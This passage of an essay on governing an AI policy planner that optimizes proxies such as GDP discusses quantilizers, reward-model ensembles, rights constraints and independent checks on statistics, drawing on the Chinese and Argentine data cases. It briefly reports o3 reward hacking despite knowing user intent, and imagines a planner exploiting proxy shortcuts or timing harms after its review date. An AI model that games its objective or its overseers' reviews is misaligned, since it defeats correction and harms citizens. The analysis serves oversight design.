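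The guarantee depends on the score never understating welfare. If the score can understate the welfare of some policies by up to $c$, the guarantee falls by a further $c(1-q)/q$. In the example with the top tenth, a $c$ of 0.05 lowers it from 0.25 to −0.20. This happens because $k$ is an average, so policies that are better than they look can offset others that are much worse than they look. GDP understates the value of any policy that gives people more free time, so the guarantee for a quantilizer that uses GDP is weaker than in the simple version.

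Carey also tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people playing as the trusted distribution. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored for leaning forward, and the optimizer leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the optimizer on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only on the hopping task, and did somewhat worse on the other two. These results are decent support for using quantilizers instead of a maximizer, but weak support for using them to improve on what officials already do.

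Repeated decisions are a bigger problem. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. The bound loosens with each draw. If a planner draws from the top 1 per cent every month, a particular sequence of three decisions can be $100^3$, or a million, times as likely as it was under the officials. Drawing once from a distribution of complete five-year plans is safer. But few governments have many such plans to draw from, so developers would have to train a model to imitate the people who write them, and the bound would then depend on how accurate the imitation was.

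Other kinds of random choice have a similar effect. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) studies a randomized form of best-of-$n$ sampling, with normally distributed errors in the score. The average error in the winning answer grows without limit as $n$ increases under ordinary best-of-$n$, but levels off at $\sigma_r^2/\sigma$ under the randomized form, where $\sigma_r$ is the spread of the errors and $\sigma$ sets the amount of randomness. However, the chosen answer no longer beats an ordinary one almost every time, and does so only about 76 per cent of the time when $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma$ both equal 1.

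### Several measures, or a changing one

A planner is less able to exploit an error in one proxy when it has to satisfy several at once. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and optimized chatbots for the lowest of their scores, or for the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They found much less overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that such ensembles do not eliminate the problem, because reward models often make the same mistakes.

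A ministry should choose measures that fail for different reasons. Five versions of GDP would all leave out free time, whereas a life-satisfaction survey would probably show if people were exhausted. But Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss something important if nobody can measure it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the proxy while the planner optimizes. They define the *sensitivity* of a good as the welfare gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources that increase requires. At each stage, the proxy contains only the goods with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the planner keeps the others fixed. For example, suppose an extra unit of resources adds 1 to a town's welfare if the planner spends it on income, 2 on free time, 3 on clean air and 5 on trust. The planner trades income for trust until these two no longer have the lowest and highest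 sensitivity. Officials then change the proxy. Under the compactness condition, this process converges to the best feasible state.

Neth's objection seems decisive. Officials would have to measure every good, because any of them might be part of the next proxy, and know how welfare responds to each. If they could do that, they would not need a proxy. The planner also has to hold the other goods constant, including those nobody can measure. Neth still accepts the broader lesson that replacing a measure when it starts to fail can help, and doing so takes much less information.

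### Treating the measure as evidence

A planner could also treat its instructions as a clue to what officials want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. The system assumes that the designer chose a stated goal because it would have worked well in the situations she had in mind, and reasons backwards by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{true goal}\mid\text{stated goal})\;\propto\;P(\text{stated goal}\mid\text{true goal})\times P(\text{true goal}).$$

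In their example, a designer who has never thought about lava tells a robot to prefer dirt paths to grass. The instruction works equally well on her map whether lava is harmless or deadly, so it is no evidence about whether lava is safe. A cautious robot that reasons this way will go around lava when it first encounters it.

Suppose officials tell a planner to raise GDP, with normal working hours in mind. Welfare might depend only on income, or on both income and free time. Moving everyone to a 75-hour week would add 10 to welfare in the first case and subtract 30 in the second, while a modest tax reform would add 3 in both. A planner that gives the two cases equal weight expects a loss of 10 from the long hours, so it chooses the reform. If it is 90 per cent sure that only income matters, it expects a gain of 6 from the long hours and chooses them instead. It would still choose the reform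 if it judged each policy by the worst plausible case, which is also how Karwowski's stopping rule works. Neither weighting the cases nor judging by the worst one helps with a good that is missing from all the possible goals.

People who find these worries overblown often say that a capable AI system would understand what the officials meant, and they are largely right. A language model trained on the economics literature can list what GDP leaves out, and one that has only been *told* to raise GDP may well treat the number as a rough guide.

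A system can know what someone wanted and do something else. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (METR, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, now an old model, cheated on programming tasks. When METR asked it ten times whether one such solution fitted the user's intentions, o3 said no every time. Training on a score rewards whatever raises the score, so understanding the user's intentions better won't necessarily make a system follow them more closely, and may help it find better ways to cheat.

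There may also be no fact about what the officials meant. Ministers who set a GDP target have probably never decided how much free time they would give up for it, and they might disagree if asked. Neth makes the related point that having a system learn people's preferences is no easier than constructing a good proxy, because under the standard theorems of decision theory, learning someone's preferences amounts to learning her utility function.

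Asking questions along the way still helps, because the information requirement that Marklund and colleagues derive applies to a *fixed* objective. A planner that finds an attractive option and then asks officials about it needs an answer only about that option. This works only if the planner describes the option honestly and the officials can judge it.

A ministry can test the claim in a simulation by offering the planner easy ways to raise the measure that clearly defeat its purpose, such as paying neighbours to swap childcare, and recording whether the planner uses them, ignores them or points them out. It should then repeat the test after further training on the score. If the planner exploits more of them than before, its understanding isn't preventing the exploitation.

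### Rights and minimum levels

A penalty for departing from current policy still allows any departure if the gain in the measure is large enough. Rights work differently. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that they are constraints on what anyone may do, rather than goals to promote. A planner that minimized the number of wrongful imprisonments might jail one innocent person to prevent a riot that would lead to five more. If it treats the right as a constraint, it may not. (Nozick left open whether a right still holds when respecting it would lead to catastrophe.)

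Minimum levels apply the same idea to outcomes. They don't have to be exactly right to be useful, as Neth's two goods show. This is where a planner that maximizes $x$ ends up when officials set a minimum for $y$:

| Minimum for $y$ | Final $x$ | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |

The best possible result is 6.64. Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints. That is true for goods nobody has thought of, but if officials can name and measure a good, they can set a rough minimum for it much more easily than an accurate weight.

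A limit can fail because of how it is worded. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) notes that many safe-learning methods limit the expected *sum* of costs over time, so a low cost at one moment can compensate for a high one at another. Similarly, a limit on the average number of days people spend in detention without charge would allow a planner to hold a few people for years, so the limit has to apply to each person.

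Someone also has to check whether a policy breaks the limit, and with thousands of drafts the checker will probably be another AI system. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies what happens when this check is imperfect. Suppose one draft in 1,000 contains a rights violation that the check misses, and that the violation lets it outscore every lawful draft. The planner then recommends a violation about 1 per cent of the time with 10 drafts, 63 per cent of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000. The paper gives conditions under which a violation becomes certain as the search grows, even if undetected violations become ever rarer. Limiting how strongly the planner selects for a high score keeps the problem from growing with the number of drafts, so a ministry that relies on rights also needs one of the other limits.

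Risk also makes absolute limits awkward. Almost any policy has some chance of violating someone's rights, so a planner forbidden to take any such chance could do almost nothing. Officials could instead allow a one-in-a-million chance of a violation for each decision, but they would also need to limit the total risk. If the planner makes 1,000 decisions a day, the chance of at least one violation within a year is about 31 per cent.

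### What caution costs

If the measure is sound, all these limits make people worse off than they could have been. In Laidlaw's pandemic task, training with the $\chi^2$ penalty achieved only about 16 per cent of the improvement that training on the true reward did, compared with about 85 per cent in the traffic and blood sugar tasks. Karwowski and colleagues accept that stopping early can lead to less true reward than optimizing without restraint, and recommend it mainly where it is essential to avoid a fall in true reward.

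The losses from limiting optimization are largest where current policy is bad. A limit that reduced growth in a poor country from 5 to 4 per cent a year would leave income 17 per cent lower after 20 years, and some people would die who could have lived. Staying close to existing policy would also preserve any injustice in it. A government in that position might reasonably let the system optimize harder, while keeping strict limits to protect the things it is least willing to lose.

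Competing governments have a worse reason to relax the limits. Suppose two neighbouring countries each have a welfare of 6 when both restrain their planners. If one relaxes its limits, it draws investment away from the other and rises to 7, while the other falls to 3. If both relax their limits, both fall to 4. Each government does better by relaxing its limits whatever the other does, so both may end up at 4 even though both would prefer 6.

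When governments compare themselves on the measure rather than on welfare, they may relax the limits even if this makes their own people worse off. The damage falls on goods that the ranking leaves out. Governments changed their rules to climb the *Doing Business* index, and Chinese officials pushed for growth even as it made the air dirtier. Both had much weaker tools than an AI planner.

An agreement to keep the limits would help if each side could check that the other was complying. Checking is difficult when the limit is a penalty or a quantile, because an official can quickly change that number in the planner's software without anyone abroad noticing. A right of appeal to a court or a minimum level of health care is much easier for outsiders to see, and a government usually has to change the law in public to remove it.

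## Checking that the measure still tracks welfare

Most limits on a planner depend on someone noticing when raising the measure stops improving people's lives. This is easy in a simulation, where the software records everything. In a real country, officials see a limited number of statistics, many of which arrive late, and the planner may be influencing any of them.

A ministry has to look for two kinds of failure. The recorded figure may be false, as China's reported grain harvest was in 1958, or it may be accurate while its link to welfare has weakened, as when GDP grows because everyone works 75 hours a week. Satellite images could confirm that growth but couldn't show whether anyone was better off. A survey of how well people sleep could reveal the exhaustion, but it wouldn't detect a forged growth figure. The ministry therefore needs at least one check for each kind of failure.

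### What to hold out

A held-out measure of welfare should cover the parts of welfare that the planner could sacrifice to raise its objective. If the objective is GDP, the measure could track sleep, free time and loneliness. If it is life satisfaction, death rates and emigration are better checks, because they don't depend on how people describe their lives. For a capability index, officials could test whether pupils can read. For an objective that counts purchases or clicks, they could ask people six months later whether they regret what they bought or clicked on.

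The planner also shouldn't be able to influence the held-out measure easily. The planner shouldn't employ the people who collect the data or know which households are in the sample. Ideally, falsifying the data would cost somebody money.

Even a well-chosen check loses its value once its results shape the planner. If a ministry adds loneliness to the objective after a bad reading, the planner is then rewarded for lowering the loneliness figure by any available means, and the ministry needs a new check. The same thing happens less visibly when officials retrain the planner after each failed check and keep the first version that passes. If every version is harmful and each has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that one passes within ten attempts is 65 per cent, even though loneliness was never part of the objective.

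The ministry can still suspend the planner after a bad reading, but it should avoid using the reading to tune the planner. If it does tune the planner this way, it should stop treating that measure as held out.

### Checking growth figures from outside

Places tend to get brighter at night as their economies grow, and a government can't easily alter what a foreign satellite records. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) used data for 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 to test whether autocracies report more growth than democracies for the same increase in light. He found that they do, and estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent would be reported as 2.7 per cent.

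This design works only if the type of government doesn't change the relationship between light and GDP in some other way. Autocracies might have more of the industries that produce output without much light. Martinez's best reply is that the gap widens when governments have more to gain from exaggerating. His April 2018 draft lists years of low growth, the run-up to elections, and the period after a country becomes ineligible for foreign aid as such times. Differences in industry are unlikely to change at those same times. He also told the Harris School of Public Policy (2022) that the excess growth is concentrated in public investment and government consumption, and doesn't appear in trade, which third parties can verify.

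Light is only a rough measure, though. *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth* (Gibson, Kim and Li, 2024) found that its relationship with GDP depends on the size of the area, the period and the satellite. In the United States, light has been declining while GDP has grown. Light is also much better at showing which places are richer than which are growing. Gibson and colleagues rechecked the study that introduced economists to these data, and found that light explained 21 per cent of the variation over time, not the 77 per cent the study had reported. Regan (2025) describes further errors in the raw images, such as bright areas that exceed the sensor's range, and a corrected series that predicts local development better.

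There is good evidence that autocracies as a group exaggerate their economic growth, but it wouldn't justify correcting one country's figure for one year, which is what a ministry checking a planner would want to do. If the planner had information that the ministry was using night-time light to check reported growth, it could also put up street lamps to make growth look higher.

Tax records allowed a more precise check in China, where local officials' promotion depended partly on growth. *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) relied on the fact that local governments had to pass on most of their value-added tax (VAT) to the central government. Until 2016 the central share was 75 per cent, so a province that invented 100 million yuan of VAT receipts would have owed 75 million in real money, much more than it cost to invent industrial output.

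Chen and colleagues assumed that industrial output had grown only as fast as industrial VAT receipts, then made related corrections for shops, wholesalers and construction. The table gives average growth from 2010 to 2016, before adjusting for inflation.

| Estimate | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Official | 11.50% |
| Industry corrected | 10.37% |
| Industry, wholesale and retail corrected | 9.96% |
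| Construction corrected as well | 9.65% |

China's National Bureau of Statistics knew that the provinces exaggerated their GDP, and from the mid-2000s it cut about 5 per cent of GDP from the total they reported. Chen and colleagues find that these cuts were roughly right until 2007 or 2008. After that the provinces exaggerated more, but the bureau did not increase its cuts. A ministry could make the same mistake if it works out a correction for its planner's figures once and never updates it.

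In a second method, Chen and colleagues estimated how provincial output had related to electricity use, rail freight, trade, light and national tax revenue before 2008, and used those relationships to predict output afterwards. In a comment published with the paper, the economist David Dollar notes that this method, without the light and tax data, gives growth of 10.88 per cent. Nearly all the difference from the VAT method comes from 2010 and 2011. China had reintroduced VAT exemptions for exporters during the financial crisis, so receipts could have lagged behind output without anyone lying. For 2012 to 2016 the two methods give overstatements of 1.3 and 1.0 points, and Dollar considers about 1 point a year the robust finding.

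That seems the right way to read the study, and it supports running two checks that could fail for different reasons. A planner with influence over tax policy could unintentionally disrupt a VAT check just by changing an exemption.

### Argentina's price index

Real GDP, real incomes and poverty rates all depend on a price index, so a government that controls the index can make several welfare measures look better at once by understating inflation. If the money value of output rises by 21 per cent and official inflation is 10 per cent, reported real GDP grows by 10 per cent. If prices actually rose by 20 per cent, real GDP grew by less than 1 per cent.

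Argentina's government took control of the national statistics office, INDEC, in January 2007. The government had earlier tried to identify the shops where INDEC collected prices, according to *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021). Official inflation soon looked too low to many Argentines, but they had little data to prove it.

*Online and Official Price Indexes* (Cavallo, 2013) compares official inflation figures with prices from supermarket websites. From October 2007 to March 2011, software recorded every price on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket each day. Cavallo combined the prices into an index using the official category weights, and did the same for one supermarket in each of four other countries. In those four countries, the online index was close to the official one. Average annual inflation in Chile was 3.00 per cent online and 3.19 per cent officially,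 and in Venezuela it was 27.43 per cent online and 29.38 per cent officially. In Argentina, it was 20.14 per cent online and 8.38 per cent officially.

This is the most convincing of the three cases because the four comparison countries show that one supermarket's prices can track a whole country's inflation over several years. The gap in Argentina therefore needs another explanation. A second Argentine supermarket gave a similar result, as did an index of goods under price controls. The method is less reliable over single months because a shop may hold a sale or raise many prices at once.

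Argentina's official inflation series rose and fell at about the same times as the series based on online prices, but Cavallo found that dividing the online rate by three gave the best approximation of the official one. An auditor who checked only whether the two moved together would have passed the official series, so a check has to compare levels as well as direction.

The false index also distorted other statistics. Recalculating with online prices raises the poverty rate for early 2011 from 9.9 to 25.9 per cent and lowers annual real GDP growth from 10 to 0.5 per cent. A ministry that kept the poverty rate out of its objective to use as a check on GDP would have found both figures favourable, because both relied on the same false index.

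In 2011 Argentina's government began to fine local economists and press them to stop collecting prices. Cavallo and Rigobon (2016) note in *The Billion Prices Project* that they could continue their own work from abroad. The manipulation of official inflation figures ended in December 2015, when a new government took office.

### Pressure on statistical offices

INDEC was in a new dispute over its inflation index in 2026. It had planned to replace the index's 2004 spending weights with weights from a 2017–18 household survey, and to publish the new index on 10 February. MercoPress' *Argentina's stats chief quits as Milei's government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026) reports that the head of INDEC, Marco Lavagna, resigned eight days before that date, and that within hours the economy minister postponed the new index until the fall in inflation was "consolidated".

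The new weights give services a larger share of the index. If services rise by 60 per cent and goods by 20, increasing the share of services from 35 to 45 per cent raises measured inflation from 34 to 38 per cent, even though the price rises are the same. El País' *Renuncia el jefe de estadísticas de Argentina por las trabas de Milei* (2026) suggests that the new index would have embarrassed the government, whose budget assumed inflation of 10.1 per cent for the year. The evidence for this is mixed. According to El Mostrador's *Salida del director de instituto de estadísticas reabre debate por credibilidad* (2026), Argentina's central bank acknowledged that the new method would have shown higher inflation over the previous two years, but the minister said it gave a slightly lower figure for January.

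Jueguen (2026) reports in *La inflación cortó la racha a la baja y fue de 2,1%* that by July prices had risen 19.3 per cent since the start of the year, even when measured with the old weights. According to Ámbito's *INDEC*, the government's spokesman conceded in late September that the official methods needed updating but ruled out an update because an election year was near.

This is much milder than the 2007 case, since these reports contain no accusation that anyone invented prices. It would also be harder to detect. The dispute was about the weight of services, and online prices cover few services. Cavallo's public website, Inflación Verdadera, also stopped publishing an index for Argentina in February 2018. The city of Buenos Aires's own index showed considerably higher inflation than the national one in July, but a single city's prices can differ from the national average without any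 manipulation.

Official statisticians can come under political pressure in rich democracies too. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report, claiming without evidence that the figures had been rigged. Even if her successors report honestly, they know they could be fired for publishing weak figures.

Political pressure is most dangerous for GDP and capability indices, because governments supply nearly all the inputs. Dashboards have the same weakness when one office produces most of the indicators. A university or polling company can more easily repeat a life-satisfaction survey. Companies hold most data on people's choices, so ministers have less influence over it. But companies have their own reasons to present the data favourably, and outsiders can seldom check it.

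### Missing and invented respondents

Surveys are most useful for finding harms that don't appear in monetary measures, but people are answering them less often. Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended its main labour-market estimates in October 2023, after the response rate for the survey behind them fell to about 17 per cent.

A low response rate does little harm if the people who refuse are like those who answer. Suppose life satisfaction averages 8 in one half of a population and 6 in the other. If half of each group responds, the survey gives the correct average of 7. If the response rate of the less satisfied group then falls to 40 per cent, the survey average rises to 7.11, although nobody is happier. Statisticians can correct for age or region because they know how many people are in each age group and region, but they can't correct directly for dissatisfaction.

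Language models can also fill in surveys. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood reports that a program he built to answer online surveys while posing as a person passed 99.8 per cent of standard attention checks and cost about five cents per completed survey. At that price, 400 fake respondents would cost about 20 dollars. If they all answered 10 in a sample of 10,000 where the rest averaged 7.5, they would raise the average by 0.1 without improving anyone's life.

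Westwood showed that this is possible, but not how often it happens. Online panels that anyone can join for payment are the most exposed. Surveys that recruit people at random addresses are safer, especially if an interviewer meets the respondents, though interviews cost far more.

Both problems affect life satisfaction most, whether it is the objective or the held-out measure. They also affect the survey-based parts of a dashboard and any index weighted by people's stated preferences. GDP is less exposed, although statisticians use surveys of firms and households to estimate it. Purchases are hard to fake in bulk because someone has to pay for them. Clicks and viewing time are easy to fake, and software that browses on people's behalf will make them harder to interpret.

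### Setting the rule in advance

Officials who have promoted a planner will be tempted to explain away a bad reading. They should therefore decide what counts as a bad reading before the planner starts, when nobody yet knows who will be embarrassed.

Take a planner that raises GDP, with life satisfaction held out. Each year an independent body puts the standard question to a new random sample of 10,000 people. If the answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of each average is $2/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.02$, and the standard error of the change between two years is

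$$\sqrt{0.02^2+0.02^2}\approx 0.028.$$

If nothing has changed, sampling error alone produces a fall of more than $1.96\times0.028$, or 0.055 points, about once in 40 comparisons. The ministry could set its trigger there, so that a review begins if GDP rises while life satisfaction falls by more than 0.055. A true fall of 0.055 would trigger the review only half the time, but one of 0.08 would do so about four times in five. Other designs, with triggers set in the same way, are less sensitive:

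| Comparison | Fall detected four times in five |
|---|---|
| Two yearly samples of 10,000 | 0.08 |
| The same, if interviewing neighbours halves the effective sample | 0.11 |
| Change compared with areas that have no planner (four samples of 10,000) | 0.11 |
| Two yearly samples of 500 from one group | 0.35 |

Even the most sensitive of these misses large losses of welfare. Losing a job lowers a person's satisfaction by about 0.7 points, so a national fall of 0.08 equals the effect of more than a tenth of adults losing their jobs. At the Treasury's valuation, that fall costs £52 billion a year for 50 million adults.

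The third design is usually worth the loss of sensitivity. A fall in the national average could come from a flood or a recession, but those would probably affect areas without the planner too. The comparison is still imperfect if the planner's policies also affect those areas or change how people use the scale.

Averages also hide harm to small groups. If a policy lowers the scores of 5 per cent of people by one point each, the national average falls by only 0.05, but a survey of 500 of those people would almost certainly detect the harm. However, if the ministry checks 20 unaffected groups at this threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. The ministry should name the groups in advance and repeat the survey with new respondents before it draws a conclusion.

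The people who run the check shouldn't depend on the people responsible for the planner. Chen and colleagues note that China's local statistical bureaus got their budgets and promotions from the local governments whose growth they measured. It would be safer to give the job to a body with a budget set for several years, a head whom ministers can't dismiss over a result, and a fixed publication calendar. That calendar should also cover changes of method. In Argentina, the government could postpone the new index until its effect on the headline figure mattered less.

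Someone outside the ministry, such as a national auditor, needs the power to suspend the objective. The rule could freeze new policies as soon as the reading crosses the trigger, and require a legislative vote to resume them. This applies Neth's idea of stopping when welfare starts to fall, but relies on a published number instead of a minister's impression. Freezes have drawbacks, and some will follow false alarms. Existing policies should usually continue during the review, since abruptly ending a benefit or a hospital contract could do more harm than keeping it for three months.

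### Harms that appear later

Yearly comparisons can't detect a harm that takes ten years to develop. Suppose a policy raises life satisfaction by 0.05 points for five years and then lowers it by 0.1 for twenty. Each person gains 0.25 WELLBYs and later loses 2. A review after five years would recommend extending the policy, and the officials who introduced it might have retired before life satisfaction fell.

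A planner that learns the date of its final review may, on its own, move benefits before that date and costs after it. Unannounced review dates or a longer evaluation period would make this harder, but with a longer period the ministry would take longer to find out about any failure.

Officials can detect some slow harms early by measuring their causes. They can record air pollution instead of waiting for lung disease, or inspect water pipes before they burst. These measurements are proxies too, and they help only with harms that somebody has already thought of.

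For the rest, the ministry can introduce the planner in some regions several years before others and follow the same people throughout, including after they move away. This comparison ends once every region has the planner, so if a harm takes longer than that to appear, officials will probably notice it only when everyone is already affected. Before approving a policy, they should therefore also ask how easily a later government could undo it.
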